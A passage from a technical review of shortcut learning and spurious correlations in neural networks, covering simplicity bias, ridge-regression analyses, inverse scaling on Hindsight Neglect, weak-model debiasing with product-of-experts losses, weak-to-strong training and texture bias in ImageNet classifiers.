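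Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. An input that is −1 for one class and 1 for the other needs one piece. An input that is 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 for the other needs two, because the second class lies on both sides of the first. The researchers proved that a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with both inputs, relies almost entirely on the simpler one. With $d$ inputs in total, its weight on the simpler input is larger by a factor of roughly $\sqrt d$. The theorem also covers overparameterized networks.

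*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the Dominoes images and reports that networks do use the photographs when the top ranks in a spectral analysis determine which features count as most important. This is further evidence that the original result comes from how networks normally train, not from a limit on what they can represent.

### Exceptions, data and the strength of each feature

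In the Dominoes training set, the digit always predicts the label, so a network that uses only the digit makes no errors on it. The X-ray datasets in which the source determined the label had the same problem. Shah and colleagues therefore also tested a simple feature that sometimes predicted the wrong label.

Each example in this test had 50 inputs. A linear rule on one input predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 predicted it perfectly but needed a boundary with six pieces. Networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units reached 98.4% to 99.9% accuracy on the training data but only 94% to 95% on test data. When the researchers randomized the simple input, accuracy fell to 50%. The networks had apparently relied on the simple input and memorized most of the training examples that didn't fit its rule. Networks trained without that input learned the complex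 ones perfectly. Tripling the width from 100 to 300 units made almost no difference.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, got a different result when they drew new examples at every training step, so that memorizing examples didn't help. Each feature in their data is the product of several bits with values 1 or −1, and products of more bits are harder to learn. Even when the spurious product matched the label in 99% of examples, a two-layer network eventually learned the core product perfectly. This took longer when the spurious feature was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. On datasets of limited size, slower learning of the core feature was associated with worse performance. Qiu and colleagues also note that networks can encode a core feature well while their predictions still depend on the spurious one.

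The amount of data therefore matters as well as the size of the model. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating learning as compression, where the best rule is the one that needs the fewest bits to describe it and correct its predictions. Suppose, for illustration, that a shortcut takes 10 bits to describe and is right 95% of the time, while a perfect core rule takes 1,000 bits. Correcting the shortcut takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the core rule needs fewer bits in total only above about 3,500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, as the training set grew, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to complex features in the same order as an optimal compressor.

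A feature can also be easy because it is strong. Fazla and Hashemi analysed the first stages of training in a simplified model and found that it learns the spurious feature faster if

$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c},$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the spurious and core features and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. With 95% agreement, as on Waterbirds, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature.

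*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) added a spurious pixel to images of handwritten digits and varied its brightness. It compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, with Muon, a newer method that learns features more evenly. SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because its bias towards the dominant feature favored the digit. Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because the same bias then led SGD to rely on the pixel. Simplicity bias can therefore reduce reliance on a spurious feature if the core feature is easier to learn.

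### Task difficulty and network size in the windmill data

Sreekumar and Boddeti varied both the difficulty of the core feature and the size of the network. Their data depend on two binary variables, $A$ and $B$, and a network relies on the shortcut when it predicts $A$ from features of $B$. In observational examples, $B$ always equals $A$, so only the interventional examples, where the researchers set $B$ independently of $A$, can show that $B$ is an unreliable guide to $A$.

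In their WINDMILL dataset, each example is a point in a disc of radius 2. $B$ determines whether the point is closer to the centre or to the edge, so a circle of radius 1 separates the two values. $A$ determines which arms of a windmill the point lies on, and the arms for the two values alternate around the centre. The researchers bend the arms by shifting the angle of each point by

$$\frac{\pi}{6}\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\lambda_{\text{off}}R}{2}\right),$$

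where $R$ is the distance from the centre. With $\lambda_{\text{off}}=0$ the arms are straight. Higher values make them wind back and forth more often, which complicates the boundary for $A$ but leaves the boundary for $B$ unchanged.

The models were fully connected networks of various widths and depths. In the main experiments, each training batch contained only observational or only interventional examples, which seems to give rare interventional examples more influence. On a separate, easy task with straight boundaries, networks trained this way learned $A$ correctly even when only 1% of the data were interventional. Networks trained on ordinary mixed batches began to rely slightly on $B$ when the interventional share fell to about 1%.

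The first measure of reliance was the relative drop in accuracy,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{obs}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{int}}}{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{obs}}},$$

from observational to interventional test data. If $B$ is a coin flip in the interventional data, a model that predicts $A$ only from $B$ falls from 100% to 50% accuracy, a relative drop of 50%. Unlike worst-group error, this measure is zero for a model that guesses.

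The second measure tests whether the network's features for $A$ and $B$ vary together on interventional data, where the two variables are independent. It takes a statistical measure of dependence between the two sets of features and divides it by its average after random shuffling. A result near 1 means no more dependence than expected by chance.

Sreekumar and Boddeti found that larger networks were more robust at a fixed difficulty, and that networks of a fixed size relied more on $B$ as the boundary for $A$ became more complex. Larger networks also did better for a given share of interventional data with the difficulty fixed at $\lambda_{\text{off}}=2$. More interventional data reduced reliance on $B$ at every size.

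Accuracy dropped sharply only when the features were strongly dependent, but on easier versions of the task they could be strongly dependent without any drop in accuracy. A network can therefore mix information about $A$ and $B$ internally and still predict $A$ correctly.

These results support the argument that a small model may be unable to compute the core feature. They also cover a case that Sagawa and colleagues left open, in which the core feature predicts the label perfectly but requires a complex function. The experiment used two-dimensional data and small networks, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be on photographs.

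### A noisy core feature reverses the order

Another of their datasets, CIRCLES, gives the opposite result. Each point lies in one of four circular regions. $A$ moves the region left or right, and $B$ moves it up or down. In the easy version, the centres are 2.5 units from each axis and the regions extend at most 2 units from their centres, so they do not overlap. In the harder version, the centres are 1.5 units from each axis, so neighbouring regions overlap and no rule can predict $A$ perfectly.

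The observational examples fall in two diagonally opposite regions, whose centres are about 4.24 units apart. These regions do not overlap, so a model that uses $B$ as well as $A$ can classify every observational example correctly. Its errors are then all on interventional examples.

On this task, larger networks relied more on the spurious feature, especially when there were few interventional examples. A likely reason is that they memorized the exceptions, although Sreekumar and Boddeti did not test this. The result matches the simulation by Sagawa and colleagues, in which the core feature was also noisy and large models did worse. Extra capacity can help a network compute a complex core feature but cannot remove noise from it.

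### Ridge regression with one core and one spurious feature

Bombari and Mondelli studied a case in which complexity does not determine how easy a feature is to learn. The label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, so even a linear model can represent the correct rule. A spurious feature is easy to learn here because of how its variance is distributed, and this distribution also affects linear probes.

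Write $x_c$ for the core features, $x_s$ for the spurious features, $y$ for the label and $f$ for the trained model. Their measure of reliance is the covariance

$$\mathcal C=\mathrm{Cov}\big(f(\tilde x_c,x_s),\,y\big),$$

where $\tilde x_c$ comes from an unrelated example, such as a truck that replaces a boat on a blue background. If the model ignores the background, the covariance is zero.

The model is ridge regression, which is linear regression with an $L_2$ penalty of strength $\lambda$. A small example shows how the penalty creates reliance. Suppose that there is one core and one spurious feature, each with mean 0 and variance 1, that their correlation is $\rho$, and that the label equals the core feature exactly. With unlimited data, the weights are

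$$w_c=\frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_s=\frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2},$$

and the covariance is $\mathcal C=\rho\,w_s$. The table gives the results for $\rho=0.9$. The last two columns are the average squared errors on data where the correlation holds and on data where the two features are independent.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Reliance $\mathcal C$ | Error with correlation | Error without correlation |
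|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.203 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
| 0.44 | 0.499 | 0.313 | 0.282 | 0.067 | 0.350 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.254 | 0.154 | 0.473 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.067 | 0.720 | 0.843 |

With no penalty, the model puts all its weight on the core feature. Splitting the weight between two correlated features lowers a penalty on squared weights. At $\lambda=0.1$, this reduces the sum of squared weights from 1 to 0.58 and adds only 0.015 to the error on ordinary data. The error is more than eight times as high on data without the correlation. Reliance on the spurious feature peaks at $\lambda=\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\approx0.44$ and then declines, because a very strong penalty shrinks both weights towards zero.

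Reliance also depends on the covariance of the features. If the correlation in this example is 0.5 instead of 0.9, reliance at $\lambda=0.1$ falls from 0.203 to 0.026. With the correlation kept at 0.9, raising the variance of the spurious feature from 1 to 4 increases reliance to 0.255, because the model can then use the feature with a smaller weight. Lowering the variance from 1 to 0.25 reduces reliance to 0.111.

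Bombari and Mondelli proved results of this kind for many features and limited data. One of their bounds on reliance grows with the largest variance of the spurious features in any direction, and shrinks the more the spurious features still vary once the core features are known. In the example, that remaining variance is $1-\rho^2$, or 0.19.

The theorem replaces $\lambda$ with a larger effective value that depends on the amount of data. This value is at most $2\lambda$ when there are twice as many examples as features. Scarce data therefore have a similar effect to a stronger penalty.

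To test the role of variance, the researchers processed photographs of boats and trucks so that the variance of the backgrounds was spread more evenly across directions. This made the backgrounds harder to learn, and reliance on them fell. Ordinary test loss rose at the same time, because a blue background helps identify boats when most boats in the test set have one.

The penalty creates a similar conflict when data is limited and noisy. A small penalty then lowers the ordinary test loss because the model fits less noise, but it also moves weight to the spurious features. In the worked example the label has no noise, so the best penalty for ordinary data is zero.

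### How overparameterization acts as a penalty

Unpenalized linear regression has an expected reliance of zero on the spurious feature. But when Bombari and Mondelli trained overparameterized two-layer networks with almost no penalty on coloured digits and on the boats and trucks, the networks still relied on it substantially.

To explain this, they analysed a random feature model like the one that Maity and colleagues used, with $p$ random features and a nonlinear function $\phi$. When $p$ is much larger than the number of examples $n$, its predictions approach those of linear regression with the penalty

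$$\tilde\lambda=\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{\tilde\mu^2}{\mu_1^2}+\frac{2d}{\mu_1^2\,p}\,\lambda .$$

Here $2d$ is the number of inputs, $\mu_1$ measures the linear part of $\phi$ and $\tilde\mu$ the nonlinear part. The first term is positive even if $\lambda=0$. The nonlinear part gives each training example a component that other examples share little of, which the model can use to fit that example individually. The noise features in Sagawa and colleagues' theorem work in much the same way.

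In a simulation with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the tanh function produced an effective penalty of about 0.05, and the model relied on the spurious features even without an explicit penalty. With a function much closer to linear, the effective penalty was about 0.005 and reliance was close to zero. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier theoretical work in which nonlinear networks similarly favored features that were more available, while linear models did not.

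The theorem applies only when $p$ is already much larger than $n$, so it does not compare small models with large ones. In that range the first term does not depend on $p$, which means that widening an unpenalized model further should barely change its reliance on the shortcut. This agrees with the random-projection experiments under ordinary training, where worst-group error levelled off as the models grew.

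### Small language models that missed the shortcut

A model can also be too weak to use the shortcut. The clearest example comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 submissions. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a person was right to accept a bet.

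The prompt begins with ten solved examples. In each, the person wins money if the bet had a positive expected value and loses money if it had a negative one. The expected value is the core feature and the outcome is the spurious one. The two conflict in the final question, where, for example, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The expected value is −$46.70, so the bet was a bad decision, but a model that relies on the outcome will label it a good one. The spurious correlation is in the prompt, and the model's weights do not change.

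The smallest models were about 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Above roughly $10^{22}$ operations of training compute, accuracy fell below 50%, so the models were systematically choosing the wrong answer. McKenzie and colleagues explain that small models could neither do the task nor detect the misleading pattern, while larger ones could detect the pattern. The small models relied less on the shortcut, but they were no more useful for judging bets because they were only guessing.

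The decline did not continue. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the same task, with these results:

| PaLM parameters | Accuracy with the original prompt | Accuracy with an added example of step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 46.7% | 54.9% |
| 8 billion | 20.0% | 56.5% |
| 62 billion | 44.8% | 90.8% |
| 540 billion | 88.3% | 97.1% |

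Wei and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models can do only an easier "distractor task", in this case recognizing whether the person won, while the largest can ignore it and calculate the expected value. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Accuracy similarly fell across three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 reached 100%.

Hindsight Neglect is therefore mainly of historical interest as a case of large models doing worse. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, 2025) gave the contest's tasks to newer models that reason at length before answering, and found that accuracy declined little as the reasoning grew longer.

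On a new task, however, longer reasoning sometimes made models rely more on weak features. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from their habits. Study hours had a correlation of 0.73 with grades, and Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on them when it answered without extended reasoning. With more reasoning, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which were less predictive. Adding solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this. Greater ability therefore does not guarantee that a model will keep using the better feature, even when it can.

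Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some tasks. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) examined 375 such cases in open-weight vision-language models. When both models reasoned step by step, the larger model's typical disadvantage disappeared, but it still did clearly worse in 96 cases. The study could not separate the effects of size, architecture and training, so these cases do not necessarily involve spurious features.

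### Which feature is within the model's reach

These cases suggest that the effect of size depends on which features a model can use. A model that can use neither the core nor the spurious feature performs at chance, as the smallest language models did on Hindsight Neglect. If a model can use only the spurious feature, it relies on that feature, and a larger model may do better because it can also compute the core one. The windmill networks fit this pattern, as do the larger PaLM models if Wei and colleagues' explanation is right.

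When a model can learn both features, making it larger does not necessarily help. The Dominoes networks could have used the photographs, but the digits were easier to learn and matched the label in every training example. If the shortcut fails on some training examples and the core feature is noisy, a larger model may even do worse, because it can memorize those examples.

A model too small to detect the spurious feature cannot use it as a shortcut, but if the core feature is harder to learn, the model will probably miss that too.

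## Small models used on purpose to detect shortcuts

If weak models learn shortcuts more readily than strong ones, a weak model can help find them. Several methods use a weak model to identify the training examples that a shortcut solves, then train a stronger model to concentrate on the rest. Clark and colleagues (2020) trained a small and a large model together. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (*Learning from others' mistakes*, 2020) and Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, 2020) trained the weak model first and then froze it. None of these three methods needs group labels for the training data.

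### A test for word overlap

All three studies trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a dataset introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). In MultiNLI, a second sentence that repeats the words of the first usually follows from it, so word overlap is a spurious feature. HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs with high overlap. The second sentence follows from the first in half of them (entailed pairs) but not in the other half (non-entailed pairs). For example, "the cat caught a mouse" does not imply "the mouse caught a cat". A model that relies only on overlap gets every entailed pair right and every non-entailed pair wrong, for an overall accuracy of 50%.

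Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned TinyBERT (4 million parameters) as the weak model and BERT-base (110 million) as the main model on the same data. With ordinary training, TinyBERT got only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs right and BERT-base got 26.7%, so the smaller model relied more on word overlap.

The researchers also examined 1,000 training examples that TinyBERT got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, the second sentence contained a negation and TinyBERT had predicted a contradiction. In another 43%, the two sentences shared many words and it had predicted that the second followed from the first. TinyBERT had therefore learned two known shortcuts without the researchers specifying either one.

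### The product-of-experts loss

The main model learns from the weak model's errors through a loss called a product of experts. For each label, the method multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\text{weak}}(y\mid x)\;p_{\text{main}}(y\mid x).$$

Training applies the usual loss to this combined prediction but changes only the main model. At test time, the main model makes predictions alone.

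With two classes, the calculation is short. Let $w$ be the weak model's log odds for the correct label and $m$ the main model's. Multiplying the probabilities is the same as adding the log odds, so the loss and the size of its slope with respect to $m$ are

$$\ell=\log\left(1+e^{-(m+w)}\right),\qquad \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial m}\right|=\frac{1}{1+e^{m+w}}.$$

The slope, or training signal, is how strongly the example pushes the main model towards the correct label. It equals the probability that the combined prediction gives to the wrong label.

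Suppose that a weak model on Waterbirds uses only the background and gives a probability of 95% to the label that matches it. If the main model is still undecided ($m=0$), the signals are:

| Image | Weak model's probability for the correct label | $w$ | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird | 95% | 2.94 | 0.05 |
| Weak model undecided | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Background conflicts with the bird | 5% | −2.94 | 0.95 |

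The weak model already classifies the first image correctly with high confidence, so the main model learns little from it. Among 100 training images, about 95 have a matching background and 5 have a conflicting one. The total signal is 95 × 0.05 = 4.75 from the matching images and 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 from the conflicting ones. At this point in training, the loss gives both groups equal influence, much as reweighting would, but without background labels.

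The signal on conflicting images also lasts longer than in ordinary training. When the main model alone assigns 95% probability to the correct label, the combined prediction still assigns it only 50%, and the signal is 0.50, compared with 0.05 in ordinary training.

This advantage has the same limit as reweighting. Once the main model fits every example with high confidence, the weak model acts like a fixed weight of $e^{-w}$ on each example and has little effect. Sanh and colleagues fine-tuned for only three passes through the data, which may have kept their main model from reaching this point.

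### How weak the weak model has to be

The table shows their accuracies on MultiNLI and HANS. The HANS averages are calculated from the two halves of the dataset.

| Model and training | MultiNLI | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs | HANS average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT, ordinary | 66.9% | 99.8% | 0.4% | 50.1% |
| BERT-base, ordinary | 84.5% | 98.1% | 26.7% | 62.4% |
| BERT-base, product with TinyBERT | 81.4% | 81.1% | 56.4% | 68.8% |
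| Same, plus the ordinary loss | 83.3% | 94.5% | 41.4% | 67.9% |
| BERT-base, product with a 41-million-parameter BERT | 28% | 3% | 97% | 50% |

The product of experts more than doubled accuracy on the non-entailed pairs, but the HANS average rose by only about 6 points because accuracy on the entailed pairs fell. Part of the gain on non-entailed pairs therefore came from the model answering "does not follow" more often.

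The weak model in the last row was larger. Sanh and colleagues tried weak models with 4.4 to 41.4 million parameters and concluded that stronger ones improve the main model's performance outside the training distribution but reduce it on ordinary data. The 97% on non-entailed pairs is weak support for this, because that main model answered "does not follow" to almost every pair in HANS. It still relied on word overlap, or something that accompanies it, but treated it as a sign of non-entailment. A weak model of this size gets many examples right by using valid evidence, and the loss then discourages the main model from learning to use that evidence too.

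Clark and colleagues had the same problem. Their small models had up to half as many parameters as the large ones, and training them first and freezing them always gave poor results, sometimes close to chance. They therefore trained both models together, minimizing the combined model's loss plus 0.2 times the small model's own loss. This encourages the small model to take over any pattern it can learn.

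The method also requires each model's final layer to predict the label as well as possible on its own, to keep the two models from learning the same pattern. If both models then used the background, their combined prediction would count that evidence twice and become overconfident. Training can correct this by making one model stop using the background.

With a small model that largely ignores word order, this method raised HANS accuracy from 61.0% to 64.4%. The gain was larger, from 57.7% to 68.4%, on VQA-CP, a set of picture questions whose most common answers differ between training and test data. When the researchers used two models of the same size, the result was often worse than ordinary training. They also chose the factor of 0.2 using examples from the shifted test distributions, so the method depended on some prior knowledge about the shortcuts.

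### Weakness from little training

The weak model can be the same size as the main model. Utama and colleagues used BERT-base for both, but trained the weak one on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples for three epochs. They had found that BERT learns an artificial shortcut early in training. In that experiment, they added a number to some sentences, and the number usually encoded the correct label. BERT soon reached 100% accuracy on test examples where the number was right and almost 0% where it was wrong.

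The product of experts raised their main model's HANS accuracy from 61.5% to 68.5% but lowered its MultiNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 80.7%. A weak model that other researchers had designed specifically to detect word overlap gave a HANS accuracy of 67.9%. This weak model had 27 times as many parameters as TinyBERT, but the gain was about the same.

The two weak models had similar accuracy. Utama and colleagues chose the amount of training so that their weak model would get 60% to 70% of the training examples it had not seen right and make most of its predictions with high confidence. TinyBERT's accuracy on MultiNLI was also in this range, at 67%. A weak model seems to be useful when it has learned the shortcut and little else, whether because it is small or because it was trained only briefly.

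Later image methods often use short training. Just Train Twice (2021) trains an ordinary network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) trains a network with the same architecture as its main one for a single pass over CelebA. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists worst-group accuracies for Just Train Twice of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. Group DRO reached 91.4% and 88.9%, but it needs group labels for the training images, whereas Just Train Twice needs them only for the validation images.

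### A simple model that relied less on the shortcut

The success of these methods shows that some weak models rely on shortcuts more than stronger ones do. This result can't be generalized to all weak models, because researchers chose the weak models to suit the method and tested them on datasets whose shortcuts were known to be easy.

In *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021) support using small networks to detect shortcuts, but they also provide a counterexample. They trained softmax regression (logistic regression for several classes) and a 56-layer ResNet on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the label, then tested both on digits without the colour.

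| Model | Coloured training, coloured test | Coloured training, ordinary test | Ordinary training, ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 97.0% | 61.7% | 90.8% |
| ResNet-56 | 99.9% | 38.4% | 99.6% |

The simple model lost 35 points without the colour and the ResNet lost 62. A likely reason for the simple model's smaller drop is that a linear model can recognize these digits fairly well, so it had access to the core feature. However, the test removed the colour instead of making it misleading, so some of the ResNet's larger drop may come from the unfamiliar look of the images.

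The result was different on photographs from 200 classes, where each class had its own artificial texture. After training on these, a one-layer convolutional network and a ten-layer ResNet both had less than 1% accuracy on photographs without the textures. The one-layer network reached only 8.5% accuracy even when it trained on ordinary photographs, so it could hardly have used the core feature.

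Dagaev and colleagues then used a small network to give suspicious images less weight. They took all 45 pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, and added a coloured line or a faint noise pattern to 30% of the images. Each image's weight was the probability that the small network gave to the wrong label. These weights distinguished images with the line from the others with 91.5% accuracy. Weights from a full-size network were 70.0% accurate, the same as assuming that no image had the line.

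The small network's weights helped most with classes that are hard to tell apart. The researchers suggest that for easy pairs, such as frogs and ships, the small network may have learned real features of the objects, which the method then discouraged the large network from using. They know of no procedure that guarantees a suitable small network.

A stronger model can also learn the same shortcut as the weak model. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025), 34-layer and 50-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 relied less on shortcuts in the images' frequency patterns but still learned them.

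### Later tests of the debiased models

A model can become more accurate on HANS and still detect the spurious feature. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder a training method pushed a language model away from biased predictions, the more information about the bias its internal representations contained. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found that every earlier method it tested made several biases easier to extract. This makes sense for a product of experts, because the main model has to detect word overlap to offset the weak model's reliance on it.

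*Let Samples Speak* (2025) objects to the assumption behind these methods, because how easily or early a model learns a feature is only an indirect sign that the feature is spurious. Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, criticize the related practice of removing biased examples from training data, because it can hide whether a model can overcome biases. They propose training on data with amplified biases and testing on examples that contradict those biases, which proved harder for models than handmade test sets.

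In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) tested whether debiasing survives distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". They used language and image models of several sizes. The students were generally more biased than their teachers, and the smallest students lost the most robustness. Results with Sanh and colleagues' weak-model method were especially sensitive to model size and random seed. Small models trained directly with a debiasing method had a smaller performance gap between ordinary and shifted test data than those that also imitated a teacher.

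### The geometric auditor

The simplest possible detector has no hidden layer. Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026), in *Fairness is Not Flat*, proposes a "geometric auditor", which is logistic regression applied directly to the input features. It marks feature $i$ as a shortcut if

$$|w_i|>\frac{2}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}|w_j|,$$

that is, if its weight is more than twice the average size of the $d$ weights. The method removes these features before training a larger network.

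The tests covered the Adult Census dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person has a high income, and an artificial problem with a planted shortcut. They included no images or text. In the census data, capital gains had a weight of 23.63, well above the threshold of 8.71. Rodriguez-Alvarez calls this feature a data leak, but capital gains are part of many people's income and may be legitimate evidence.

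Adding large capital gains to the records of people with low incomes changed all of the original network's predictions and none of the pruned network's. The pruned network's predictions could not have changed, because it no longer received that feature. Changing people's marital status to "husband" was a more informative test. It altered 21.18% of the original network's predictions and 7.66% of the pruned network's.

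The rule identifies features that a linear model uses heavily, whether or not they are spurious, so it would also remove a core feature that strongly predicts the label. The size of a weight also depends on the feature's units, so rescaling the data could change which features the rule removes.

### Strong models trained on a weak model's labels

In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns to reproduce a weak model's labels instead of avoiding its mistakes. The strong model often becomes more accurate than the weak model, but it might also inherit the weak model's shortcuts. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied when this happens.

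Their theory concerns regression with features from pretrained models. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the minority group's share of the teacher's labelled data, $\eta_u$ its share of the unlabelled data that the teacher labels for the student, and $\eta_t$ its share of the test data. If the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways and the student has plenty of data, the errors due to the spurious correlation are

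$$\text{teacher: } c\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2,\qquad \text{student: } c\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2,$$

with the same constant $c$. Suppose that the minority makes up 5% of the teacher's data and 50% of the test data. The teacher's error is then $0.2025c$. If the minority also makes up 5% of the student's data, the student's error of this kind is zero. If the student's data are balanced, its error is $0.2025c$, the same as the teacher's. A likely reason is that the teacher's labels are least reliable for the minority, and a balanced set contains more of them.

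Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on Waterbirds and three other image datasets. They paired five pretrained networks as teachers and students, froze their features and trained only the final classifiers. When the teacher was trained on imbalanced data, students outperformed it on average if their own data had the same imbalance, but their advantage shrank as their data became more balanced. When the teacher was trained on balanced data, more balanced data helped the students.

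These gains are relative to the teacher, so a student can outperform its teacher and still rely on the shortcut. The researchers also ranked the networks by accuracy, not size, so the study is more about weak supervision than low capacity.

They then retrained each student on the examples where it was most confident, using a loss that penalizes disagreement with the teacher less harshly. This further raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by a relative 21%.

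Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, show that a linear student, such as a linear classifier on frozen features, copies only the teacher errors that its features can express. The teacher's accuracy alone therefore does not determine what the student inherits. In one example, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. By the same reasoning, a student can inherit a teacher's reliance on the background only if its frozen features encode the background.

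## AlexNet and larger image classifiers on texture and shape

AlexNet had no advantage over a deeper network on X-rays from new hospitals, but it stood out in a well-known test on everyday objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) compared it with three other convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that also includes VGG and ResNet. The study tested whether networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects by shape, as people mostly do, or by texture, such as fur or skin.

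### The cue-conflict test

The test uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures from 16 categories, such as cat, elephant and clock, and kept only photographs that all four networks classified correctly. They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the texture of another, to make images such as a cat with elephant skin. ResNet-50 gave that image a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant.

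They made 1,280 images and excluded the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. The shape bias is the proportion of shape answers among all answers that match either cue:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}.$$

Answers that match neither cue do not count.

| Network | Layers of weights | Parameters | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 60 million | 42.9% |
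| GoogLeNet | 22 | 7 million | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 26 million | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 million | 17.2% |
| Humans | – | – | 95.9% |

By this measure, AlexNet, the shallowest network, relied on texture less than the others did, although it still chose texture more often than shape. Shape bias does not consistently follow depth, since VGG-16 has the second-fewest layers and the lowest shape bias. Among the three deeper networks, shape bias falls as the number of parameters rises, but AlexNet has the second-most parameters and the highest shape bias. SqueezeNet, a very compact network reported in an appendix, also favored texture, so small size alone does not prevent texture bias.

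### Texture as useful evidence

Elephant skin is good evidence of an elephant in almost any ordinary photograph, so texture in ImageNet differs from the backgrounds in Waterbirds, which were planted as a spurious feature. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate how informative texture is with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can use only small patches of an image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

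The researchers suggest that texture may be a "shortcut", because a network that can solve the task with texture doesn't need to learn shape. To test this, they replaced the texture of every ImageNet image with that of a randomly chosen painting. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. The architecture therefore had enough capacity to use shape, and its usual texture bias came from the training data.

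The cue-conflict test thus measures which of two useful features a network relies on more. A network with a high shape bias could still rely on a hospital's X-ray markers, because these also have shapes.

### The effect of training on shape bias

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained several architectures on ImageNet and tested them on the same kind of image. They also reported how often each network chose the shape or the texture as a share of all images:

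| Network | ImageNet accuracy | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.4% | 16.4% | 41.8% | 28.2% |
| VGG-16 | 71.8% | 7.6% | 60.1% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 80.3% | 15.1% | 50.2% | 23.1% |

AlexNet again had the highest shape bias, but its score was 15 points lower than in the 2018 study. That difference between two versions of AlexNet is larger than the 9-point gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 in the table, so details of training or scoring can affect measured shape bias more than the choice between these architectures.

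AlexNet gave more shape answers than VGG-16 and ResNet-50, so its higher shape bias does not come only from failing to recognize textures. But when Hermann and colleagues trained AlexNet and Inception-ResNet v2 on the central part of each photograph, AlexNet gave slightly fewer shape answers (19.3% compared with 19.8%). Its shape bias was still about 10 points higher, because it gave far fewer texture answers (32.1% compared with 51.2%).

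Networks are usually trained on random crops, some covering as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop can cut off an object's outline while leaving plenty of texture. Training on central crops instead raised the shape bias of all four networks by 5 to 9 points.

Other changes to training had a larger effect. Hermann and colleagues distorted the colours, added blur and noise, used larger crops and trained for longer. Together this raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% and its shape answers from 11.7% to 38.3%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%. The 43-point increase in shape bias within one architecture is much larger than the 17-point range among the four networks in the table.
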